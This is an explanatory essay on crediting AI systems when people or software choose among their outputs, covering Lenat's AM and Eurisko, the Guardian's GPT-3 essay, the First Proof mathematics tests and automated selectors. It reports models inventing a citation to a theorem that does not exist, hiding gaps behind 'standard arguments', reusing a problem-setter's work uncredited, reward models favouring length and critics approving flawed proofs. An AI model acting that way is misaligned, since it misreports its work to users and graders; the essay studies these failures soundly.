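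Like Hans, the system with 50 proofs offered a series of candidates, and a person who understood the subject indicated which one was right. If a job applicant gave 50 answers to a question while watching the interviewer's face, we wouldn't say he knew the answer. Much of an expert's value lies in knowing when she is right, and on this evidence the system cannot identify a correct proof of the user's theorem by itself.

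However, the comparison with Clever Hans understates the system's contribution in two ways. Hans's questioner knew the answer before asking, but the user had no proof of her theorem until the model wrote one, so she could not have leaked it. Hans also offered the same candidate answers to every question, while the model would have written different proofs for a different theorem.

### When checking is much easier than finding

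In some tasks, recognising the right answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose a user multiplies two 20-digit prime numbers and asks a system to recover them from the product. The system gives 50 pairs of numbers, one of which is correct. A ten-year-old with a calculator that can handle 40-digit numbers could find it by multiplying each pair. The child would clearly not have supplied an essential part of the ability to factor large numbers.

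There are about 2 × 10^18 primes of that length, so the chance that 50 random guesses include one of the two factors is about 1 in 2 × 10^16. Finding either factor means picking out one possibility among 10^18, which takes about 60 bits of information. Choosing one of 50 answers supplies at most 5.6 bits, so the system must have supplied at least 54. With Hans, the questioner supplied all of the 4.3 bits needed to pick a number from 1 to 20.

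But a system doesn't earn credit for an answer just because the answer is easy to check. For example, 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, and its smaller factor must be one of the 24 primes below 90. A program that guessed at random among those primes would find the factor within 50 attempts 88 per cent of the time. The child can check this answer as easily as the other one, but finding it this way is no evidence of any skill at factoring.

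The user's contribution is therefore small when almost anyone could recognise the right answer, and the system's contribution is large when a system without the ability would almost never produce that answer. Both conditions hold for the 20-digit primes and for a hard proof written in a language that software can check. A long proof in ordinary prose meets only the second condition, because it can be very hard to check. The same is true of most medical diagnoses, legal arguments and business plans. People who credit the user have a good point in these cases.

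### What is it for a model to have a capability?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "can". Suppose a woman who has never played darts throws 50 of them and hits the bullseye once. In one sense she can hit the bullseye, because she just did. But a team captain who asks whether she can hit it wants to know whether she would usually succeed when the team needs a bullseye.

Harding and Sharadin argue that when people evaluate models, they normally want to know about ability in the captain's sense. They build on an idea that goes back to David Hume, that being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried. Since it is unclear whether a model ever tries to do anything, they use a minimal definition of trying, in which an output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task.

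One definition is that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output counts as an attempt. The conditions include the prompt, the temperature and other settings. Reliable success is necessary but not enough, because a model that repeats answers from its training data may succeed every time without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

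Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether an output is an attempt by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told by a user to output 57 whatever the question would fail this test, even though its answer to 23 + 34 is correct.

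By this standard, the user has not shown that her system can prove the theorem, because all 50 outputs were attempts and 49 failed. Under the definition, a tester may set aside outputs that are not attempts, such as a refusal or a limerick, but not failed attempts. The definition is still consistent with the correct part of Branwen's argument, since a single prompt that worked reliably would be enough to show the capability, however many other prompts had failed.

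Someone could object that the user's choice is just another condition, like a good prompt, and that the system succeeds quite often under it. The definition alone does not rule this out. It excludes prompts that give away the answer, because the output is then better explained as copying, but choosing among outputs afterwards doesn't change what the model did to produce them.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind before anyone sees it. They argue that the model keeps its ability to produce such outputs, while the model and filter together lack it. A user who discards a model's wrong proofs is also filtering its outputs. The same reasoning suggests that this filtering doesn't give the model an ability it lacked, and that the gain belongs to the model and user together.

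They also give a useful rule that whatever stays the same every time people evaluate a model counts as part of it. A proof checker that came with every copy of the system would count, but a particular mathematician who happened to be using it that week would not.

### Slips and missing knowledge

Psychologists and linguists often distinguish competence, which is underlying knowledge, from performance, which is actual behaviour. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip in performance, while one who cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks competence in that language. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines.

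If the 49 wrong proofs were slips, the user only helped the system show what it knew. Firestone describes how researchers have separated slips from missing knowledge in other minds. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they don't understand gravity. When researchers showed them objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared longer, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall.

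In another experiment, researchers suspected that chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract. They raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Signing made the test fair, so his failure is evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, and Firestone accepts it as such.

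In both experiments, the researchers removed an obstacle unrelated to the knowledge they were testing. Millière and Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary factors. One of their examples comes from a study of grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. A model asked which of two sentences is better English may choose the wrong one. It often does better when the tester instead compares the probabilities it gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Tracking grammar and answering questions about grammar are separate abilities, so the question is an unfair test of whether the model tracks grammar.

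Proving a theorem involves seeing that each step follows from the ones before, so telling a valid proof from an invalid one is part of the ability to prove. The user who picked out the valid proof therefore did more than remove an obstacle. Other tasks could be different. If a client asks for 50 logos and picks the one she likes best, her taste is not part of the ability to draw, and her choosing looks much more like an auxiliary factor.

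Millière and Rathkopf also treat a lack of computing as an auxiliary factor. In one experiment they describe, a model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. With little computing, it favored the wrong answer, "jars", and with more, it favored the right one, "glow sticks". A defender of the system with 50 proofs might say the extra attempts were also just more computing.

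The longer computation ended with the model favoring one answer, whereas 50 attempts end with 50 answers. Extra attempts reveal a hidden ability only if the system can use them to settle on one answer. The programming model Codex could do this to a limited extent. Using its own probabilities to choose among its answers raised its score, but far less than using the benchmark's tests did.

Millière and Rathkopf conclude that success and failure are both "defeasible" evidence about a system's capabilities, meaning that further evidence can overturn the conclusions drawn from them. This seems more accurate than Branwen's slogan, which implies that success proves a capability and that failure is no evidence against it.

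### What changes when the user changes?

If the capability belongs to the user and the system together, replacing the user should change the result. A friend who knows no mathematics would have to pick one of the 50 proofs at random, and would almost certainly publish a wrong one. With a program that can check the proofs, he would do as well as the user did. An experiment could measure how much the choice of person matters by giving the same outputs to different selectors.

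Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can do something from the claim that certain people can do it with the model. A model might be unable to write malware even though inexperienced programmers can write malware using it. Claims of the second kind have to name the kind of user, because "people can prove theorems with this system" could be true of professors and false of first-year students.

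Calling a capability joint does not show how much the user and the system each contributed. An expert who picked every word from UNIFORM's random suggestions could use it to write out any proof she already knew, but all the ability would be hers. A tester would have to replace the system as well as the user to discover this. If the expert did equally well with a different random generator, her success did not depend on anything specific to UNIFORM.

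The Shapley value, a standard method in economics for dividing credit in such cases, averages what each party adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Suppose the user alone never succeeds, the system alone succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and the pair succeeds 64 per cent of the time when the user can choose from 50 attempts. The system adds 2 percentage points if it comes first and 64 if it comes second, an average of 33. The user adds nothing if first and 62 points if second, an average of 31.

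The method splits the credit almost equally, although the model wrote every line. It gives each party exactly half whenever neither can achieve anything alone, regardless of what each did. This is a useful measure of how much each party is needed, but finding out where the mathematics came from requires examining the work itself.

### AM, the program that found prime numbers

The question of credit long predates language models. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician. It started with elementary ideas about sets and used several hundred rules of thumb to invent new concepts and decide which were worth exploring. AM arrived at the natural numbers, prime numbers, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

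AM's user could influence what it explored. According to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, one of AM's rules gave higher priority to any concept the user had recently mentioned. A mathematician who showed interest when AM reached numbers with exactly two divisors would therefore have pushed it towards primes. This influence is closer to prompting than to choosing among finished outputs, and a list of AM's discoveries would not show it.

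In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a detailed critique of Lenat's program AM. They accepted that its results looked impressive but complained that its methods were obscure, and they found places where Lenat's written account did not seem to match the program. Nobody could tell from the published evidence how much of a discovery came from general rules and how much from steps Lenat had written with the result in mind. The critique therefore leaves open how much of the credit belongs to AM and how much to Lenat.

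In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation of why AM had worked. AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by changing them slightly. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, even a random change often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Like the program guessing factors of 8,051, AM had a good chance of finding something valuable without much skill. Some of its success therefore came from Lenat's choice of Lisp.

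### Eurisko and the Traveller tournament

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to enter a national tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships with a budget of a trillion credits. Most players entered about 20 ships, each with one enormous weapon. Eurisko's fleet had a large number of stationary ships with light armour and many small weapons, and it won. The organisers then changed the rules, but Lenat and Eurisko won again in 1982.

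Eurisko tested its designs in about 10,000 simulated battles, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. In the article, Lenat splits the credit "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and says neither could have won alone. He said the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He said he recognised the importance of the rest, and sometimes caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of Eurisko's time.

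Lenat's account of his routine helps to explain his 60 per cent share, which seems large if the program had every new idea and recognised most of the good ones. Each morning, after about 12 hours of computing, he went through the results, removed rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked.

Lenat was therefore making choices while the work was still under way, and each morning's choices affected what Eurisko explored the next night. If he made only ten decisions a day to keep or discard a rule, his decisions over four weeks could have conveyed up to 280 bits of information, compared with 5.6 bits for the user who picked one of 50 proofs. He also wrote the program and decided to enter the tournament.

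*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* is more sceptical, suggesting that Lenat won the tournament himself and used Eurisko as a tool for simulations that would have been tedious by hand. It adds that giving the program even 40 per cent of the credit for the win is probably too generous, because Lenat was promoting his software.

Lenat's interest in the outcome is a good reason to doubt the exact figure. But he had never played the game before, and he beat devoted players two years running with fleets unlike most of theirs. That would be surprising if the program had only saved him arithmetic. The simulated battles also gave Eurisko its own test of which fleets were good, and the system with 50 proofs had no such test.

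For many years outsiders could not check any of this because they did not have the code. Enthusiasts have since found it and appear to have got it running on a simulation of the old hardware. Someone could now run Eurisko without the morning inspections, or with a different person making them. If the fleets were just as good, Lenat's estimate of 60 per cent would look too high. Such a test would be much better evidence than anyone's estimate.

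### The Guardian's essay by GPT-3

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3's task was to explain why people have nothing to fear from artificial intelligence.

According to a note below the essay, the Guardian wrote the instructions and the opening lines, and a student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave them to GPT-3. The model produced eight essays. The editors picked the best parts of each, cut some lines and paragraphs, and rearranged others. They said they could have published any one of the essays whole, and that editing them had taken less time than editing many articles by people.

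The headline was misleading but partly true. GPT-3 wrote the sentences apart from the opening, so the essay is fair evidence that it could write fluent sentences and short passages. Branwen estimated that he liked about one in three to five of its poems, which suggests that good passages were not extremely rare.

The essay is much weaker evidence of GPT-3's ability to write longer pieces. A good opinion piece needs an argument that develops from one paragraph to the next, and the editors decided which paragraphs to include and in what order. Picking one of eight whole essays involves a single choice, while assembling ten paragraphs from those essays involves at least ten, and more if the order also changes. The published text therefore cannot show whether GPT-3 could sustain an argument.

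The editors' comparison with human writers overlooks that a columnist normally submits one draft, which she has judged to be her best. Newspapers do cut and rearrange their columnists' work, but an editor who spliced together eight drafts from one columnist would probably think he had written part of the column.

Critics at the time said the newspaper should have published all eight essays, which would have cost almost nothing online. Readers could then have judged whether any one essay was good enough to print, and how much the editors had improved on it.

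### Which view suits which question?

People who want to know what someone could extract from a system should give it credit for outputs that a user chose. This applies to dangerous capabilities, because a criminal who wants malware can discard 49 programs that fail and use the one that works. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a model succeeding in a single situation may be cause for concern. It also applies to unsolved problems when a reliable checker is available, since one correct proof is enough. In both cases, anyone claiming a capability should report the number of attempts and who or what could recognise a success.

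The joint view is the most useful one for a hospital or law firm considering buying a system, because the buyer wants to know what its own staff will get from it. A hospital can learn little from a demonstration by the seller's best expert about what a tired junior doctor will do with the same outputs. It should have some of its junior doctors use the system on cases with known answers, and count both the right and the wrong outputs they accept.

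The people who refuse to count the user's choice are right when the question is what a system will do alone. The relevant figure is then the unaided success rate, which is about 2 per cent for the user's theorem. This rate also matters for OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous" systems, and for any plan to let software act before a person has looked at its work.

Confusion arises when people do not say whether they are asking what a system can do alone or what somebody could extract from it. Marcus and Brundage made a bet, at ten-to-one odds, on how many of ten difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. One reader complained that the terms do not specify whether success must be repeatable, so a single legal brief without invented facts might be enough for one of the tasks. That brief should count if the bet is about what somebody could extract, but if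 it is about what the system can do alone, the judges would need to see every brief it wrote.

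## How do AI systems do at research mathematics when nobody chooses for them?

In October 2026, the best of five AI systems solved nine out of ten research problems in mathematics without human help. The result comes from First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February to find out how well AI systems solve such problems "on their own, without an expert in the loop".

Each batch has ten problems that came up in somebody's research. Mathematicians have solved them but not published the solutions, so a system can't look up the answers, and the graders know that a fairly short solution exists. In the February batch, participants could help their systems as much as they liked, but in June and October the organisers ran every system themselves.

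### February: anyone could take part

For *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues took the February questions from their own work, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most came from lemmas, smaller results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. The group posted its proofs in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

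Before settling on ten questions, the group had tried about 20 on models from Google and OpenAI. It gave the systems one attempt at each question and did not reply to answers or rerun queries, although it expected that doing so would have produced better answers. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were sound. Even that figure may reflect human selection. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) discuss the "best responses" they could get from public systems. If the two sound proofs are among these, somebody had already chosen among the responses to each question.

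OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published its attempts at the end of 13 February, Pacific time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on feedback from experts, at least six had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February the company had lowered that number to five, because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. Several other attempts were still under review.

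OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that people helped the model in several ways. Researchers sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After expert feedback, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they published the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment".

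The model was also still in training. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, later solved problem 6, and solved problem 4 two days after that. So anyone who retried a problem after a few days was using a better system.

OpenAI's five likely successes are thus the joint work of the model and OpenAI's researchers. To estimate the model's share, readers would need the number of attempts it made at each problem, which OpenAI's account does not include. If "a few" meant four attempts, each with an even chance of success, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time. OpenAI did publish an attempt at every problem, including those it had little confidence in, so readers can count the problems the model got wrong, though not the discarded attempts.

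Choosing a correct proof can be hard. Although OpenAI had consulted experts, one of the six proofs it singled out, the one for problem 2, was wrong.

Human help may not explain all of the difference between OpenAI's five and the organisers' two, because OpenAI used a newer model than the public ones the organisers tested. Scientific American reports that the companies' "opaque, internal efforts" vastly outperformed their public models in February. Outsiders could not tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the people using it.

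### June: the organisers run every system

For the June batch, the organisers removed the human help by running each system themselves on rented computers that they controlled (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received ten problems and had up to 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further interaction. No person could choose among its outputs, although a harness could still make many attempts and choose among them itself.

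Entrants had to use publicly available models and let the organisers publish their code, solutions and logs. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* names the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Google DeepMind's Aletheia as notable absentees. Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The June scores therefore reflect what the public could use at the time, and the companies may have had stronger systems.

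The problems had human proofs of at most eight pages. Gilbert's behind-the-scenes account, *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of candidates at around 20. Contributors first tried their problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result. They dropped another at its author's request after a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. This screening probably made the batch harder than a random sample of questions from a mathematician's week.

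Thirty expert referees agreed to grade the results. They saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, without knowing which system had written them. Blind grading was particularly important because Anthropic and OpenAI had given the project unrestricted donations, and company donations helped to fund the referees' research.

At least two referees read each solution and recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. They treated a gap in a proof as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without having the repair checked. A correct and comprehensible proof could not get a verdict worse than minor revisions, however badly written it was. The organisers counted the top two verdicts as passes.

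OpenAI's entry was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, given a single prompt. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) were built mainly on the same model. Princeton's harness, Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its team reported that technical faults had corrupted the run.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
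|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
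| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much to run as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two problems that the model alone did not, but returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers.

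The best solution was ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, which concerns an equation with constant random noise. The problem had taken its human authors four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used a different method and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Problem 7 was much easier. Its authors had solved it with a counterexample after a few hours, and all four systems found one too.

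An incomplete answer could still pass. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and the full answer is unknown. The human authors had proved it for probabilities up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that seems to be new. It also found counterexamples for most values above 1/3. The referees passed this as correct and original work, although it missed the authors' main idea.

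### Why the wrong proofs were hard to spot

The June referees repeatedly criticized solutions for covering the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but the hardest step only briefly, sometimes with a claim that it followed from "standard arguments".

Problem 8's authors, for example, estimated beforehand that a system had a 60 to 70 per cent chance of working out the answer and constructing the required map, but only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of correctly verifying that the map worked. ChatGPT's solution was readable until the crucial step, which consisted of one vague paragraph and several irrelevant citations. ProofCouncil wrongly claimed that the fact it needed was already in the literature. The referees thought this fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

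ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 was worse. It cited a theorem that immediately implied the required result, supposedly from a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil also failed on this problem, but its answer made clear that it had not proved the main result.

Even correct solutions could be misleading about where their ideas came from. All three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two didn't cite it, and the third cited it only as background for its second half, although it was the first half that followed Schwartz. ProofCouncil reused his labels and some of his phrasing, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would probably get a human author's paper rejected immediately.

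These faults make output selection harder. A reader who checks only a few pages of a wrong proof may well pick the careful, correct ones. In problem 5, ChatGPT treated a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, an error the organisers thought would be subtle for a non-expert. Harvard FAS quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, as saying that a main finding in June was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

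### October: marks for leaving a problem blank

The October test kept the 24-hour limit and the ban on human input, but allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts again graded the solutions blind. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5.

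The organisers introduced negative marks to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than give a wrong answer. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank earns nothing. A system that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) points, or 2p − 1, so it should answer only when p is above one half. The system with 50 proofs is right 2 per cent of the time, so it would lose 0.96 points on average by answering. To do well, a system has to judge whether its own proof is correct, which the user did for her system.

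*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of problems each system solved. The costs come from the project's announcement, which lists them for only three of the systems.

| System | Main models | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
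| GPT-6 Astra | None besides itself | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Seven out of ten is the closest figure here to a single model's unaided success rate, and achieving it cost only $36. ProofCouncil did better by using several models, at about 50 times the cost. Extra software did not always help. MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself.

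Anthropic's Siege solved three of the ten problems and left some blank. Astra answered all ten, and seven of its answers met the threshold. Siege would therefore have given a user four fewer correct proofs than Astra, though a user who had to check every answer might prefer a system that sometimes leaves a blank.

Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. All of its submissions contained major errors, and reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof (2026) concludes that open-weight systems are far behind at research mathematics. That may well be true, but one model in one harness is weak evidence for it, especially since MerLean did much worse than the model it was built on.

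Citations had improved since June but were still a problem. Referees found them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative average marks for exposition, so even a correct proof could be hard to read.

Jiang and colleagues also ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the October problems and recorded nine solutions. A language model inside the harness judged these solutions, and no expert has graded them. They also let the search run past its original time limit on two problems. They say their result therefore can't be ranked against ProofCouncil's.

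### Did the best system solve six or seven problems in June?

The October announcement does not quite match the June verdicts. First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's model seven, each two more than in the previous batch. That implies June scores of seven and five, but the referees credited ProofCouncil with only six. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported at the time that the best model got "six or seven" basically right.

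ProofCouncil's score of seven probably includes credit for problem 6, which it left blank because of the server errors. The June organisers thought it plausible that its answer would have been essentially flawless, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's was and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as that model on every other problem. Counting major revisions as a success would also give ProofCouncil seven but, unlike crediting the blank, would raise OpenAI's score from five to six.

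Giving the harness credit for problem 6 is reasonable when judging its design, but a person who had left it running overnight would still have found no proof in the morning. By the referees' actual verdicts, ProofCouncil improved by three problems in October, not two.

### How far can the batches be compared?

OpenAI scored about five in February with an unreleased model and human help, five in June with a public model and no human help, and seven in October. The February and June scores could be about the same because the human help added nothing, or because it made up for a weaker model or harder problems. By October, the problems, the model and the marking scheme had all changed again.

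Ten problems is also a small sample. If a system had a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem in both June and October, its score would rise by two or more about a quarter of the time by chance alone. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) says that First Proof probably gives mathematicians the most comprehensive picture of what AI can do in research, but that it has not been running long enough for meaningful extrapolation.

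The October announcement also says, correctly, that at least one system solved each of the ten problems. But to get all ten proofs, a user would have needed to know which system to trust on each problem. ProofCouncil solved every problem except one about geodesic boundaries, which Astra solved. Astra missed three others, so both systems were right on six problems and only one was right on the other four.

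Someone who always chose correctly between the two would get all ten. Someone who tossed a coin for each problem would get eight on average, which is worse than using ProofCouncil every time. The referees could have made the correct choice each time, but only after thirty experts had met to grade the solutions.

Mathematicians had already solved every problem in the June test, so Gulf News was wrong to take the results as a sign that humans were still winning. The contributors would have scored 100 per cent between them because the test left out the questions they had tried and failed to solve. In that sense, the human proofs were selected outputs too. No mathematician attempted all ten problems in 24 hours. In February, OpenAI suggested that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of that month's problems in one week, which would be a fairer comparison.

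The choice of problems also affects how well the scores predict success on open problems. All the First Proof problems have a known solution of a few pages, whereas an open problem may need a very long proof or have no proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it, or about 9 per cent. If that count holds up, it is a remarkable number of solutions, but the rate is far below Astra's 70 per cent.

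To measure what selection adds, someone would have to give the same model the same problems many times and compare its typical attempt with the best one an expert could pick. At October's prices, ten runs of Astra on all ten problems would cost about $360. Most of the effort would go into checking the 100 proofs. In October, thirty referees spent two days on fewer than 50.

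## What if software does the choosing?

Software can choose among outputs much faster than a panel of referees can, and before anyone sees them. If the user's chat system had made all 50 attempts by itself, checked them and shown her only the correct proof, she would have had no reason to suspect that there were 49 others.

Developers automate the choice in five main ways: a vote among the answers, a trained scoring model, a second model as critic, a set of tests, and a formal proof checker. Each method relies on some source of knowledge, and that source affects how much of the result we should credit to the model.

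### Majority vote

The simplest method is to make many attempts and return the most common answer. It needs no knowledge beyond the model's own. It works because correct attempts reach the same answer, while wrong ones often differ. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote over 100 attempts will almost always be right.

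The vote fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Voting over 100 attempts then lowers its success rate from 30 to about 12 per cent, and more attempts lower it further. For this reason, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports separate results for questions on which fewer than half of a model's 32 attempts were correct. It also tests an even cruder selector, which picks the attempt with the shortest reasoning, because a model that has to try one idea after another is often wrong.

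A vote also needs a program to decide which answers are the same. If the program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, it splits the vote for the right answer, and if it ignores a minus sign, it counts wrong answers as votes for the right one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes both failures. Voting would not help the user with 50 proofs, because all 50 end by claiming that the theorem follows, and no two make the same argument.

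### Scoring models

A scoring model, or reward model, takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on answers that people or other models have already judged. The selection software then uses it to score every attempt and returns the one with the highest score. What the reward model learns about good answers comes from the original judges, so it can pick up their disagreements. It can also learn a shortcut, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

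*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) compared methods for selecting one of a model's answers, using four sets of questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, answered each question 100 times.

| Selector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 68.4% |
| The model checking its own answers | 68.2% |
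| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 judges | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% |

(The paper prints an average of 66.9 per cent for the model checking its own answers, but its four results average 68.2.)

A perfect selector would have gained 23.5 percentage points over taking the first answer. Voting gained about four of these, and self-checking gained none. Averaging ten reward models was worse than using the top-ranked one alone, because the average gave the poor models as much weight as the good ones.

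Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, gives accurate judges more weight. It estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree. Two judges who make their mistakes independently will agree 82 per cent of the time if each is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 52 per cent of the time if each is right 60 per cent of the time. Real judges share some biases, especially on hard questions, so they may also agree because they have made the same mistake.

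Weaver's gain is impressive, but it took 3,300 judgements per question. The method also used the correct answers to about 1 per cent of the test questions. On a harder set of competition problems, Weaver had trouble finding the correct attempts because there were very few of them. The user with one correct proof in 50 attempts has the same problem.

### Critics

A critic is a language model that judges whether an attempt is right. It needs only a prompt, so developers can use it on proofs and other long outputs, where voting does not work. The information it uses comes from its training and from whoever wrote the prompt.

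*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses AI critics to choose proofs for olympiad problems. Three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model mark each finished proof out of 7, following a prompt based on International Mathematical Olympiad marking. The software averages 48 marks for each proof and submits the one with the highest average, or the shorter one if two proofs tie.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models as critics on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 87.7 per cent, which is the average of the rates at which it accepted correct proofs and rejected wrong ones. If both rates were 87.7 per cent for the user's 50 proofs, the critic would probably accept the correct proof, but also about six wrong ones.

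Naik and colleagues found two common reasons why critics accepted wrong proofs. Some repeated the flawed argument and approved it, while others filled a gap with their own argument and never mentioned the gap. One of the team's better prompts uses the second tendency by asking the critic to repair the proof, then reject it if the repairs were substantial.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. One strict step-by-step prompt reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 per cent and generally made critics more likely to reject correct proofs. Some much smaller models did about as well as Gemini when given a set of prompts aimed at different kinds of error. The team found these prompts through an automated search that used human-graded proofs, so some of the improvement came from the graders.

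Using several critics does not necessarily help. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of models agreed with human graders no better than its best member did.

### Can models recognise their own correct answers?

Often the critic is the same model that wrote the attempts. This case is the most relevant to the user's system because that system has not shown that it can recognise a correct proof.

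In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs for each problem. Without selection, 26 per cent of the proofs were correct. When the model scored each proof separately and the software took the one with the highest score, 36 per cent of the chosen proofs were correct. This rose to 47 per cent when the model ranked the proofs by comparing them with one another. So o4-mini could identify some of its own correct proofs, and it did better when it could compare proofs.

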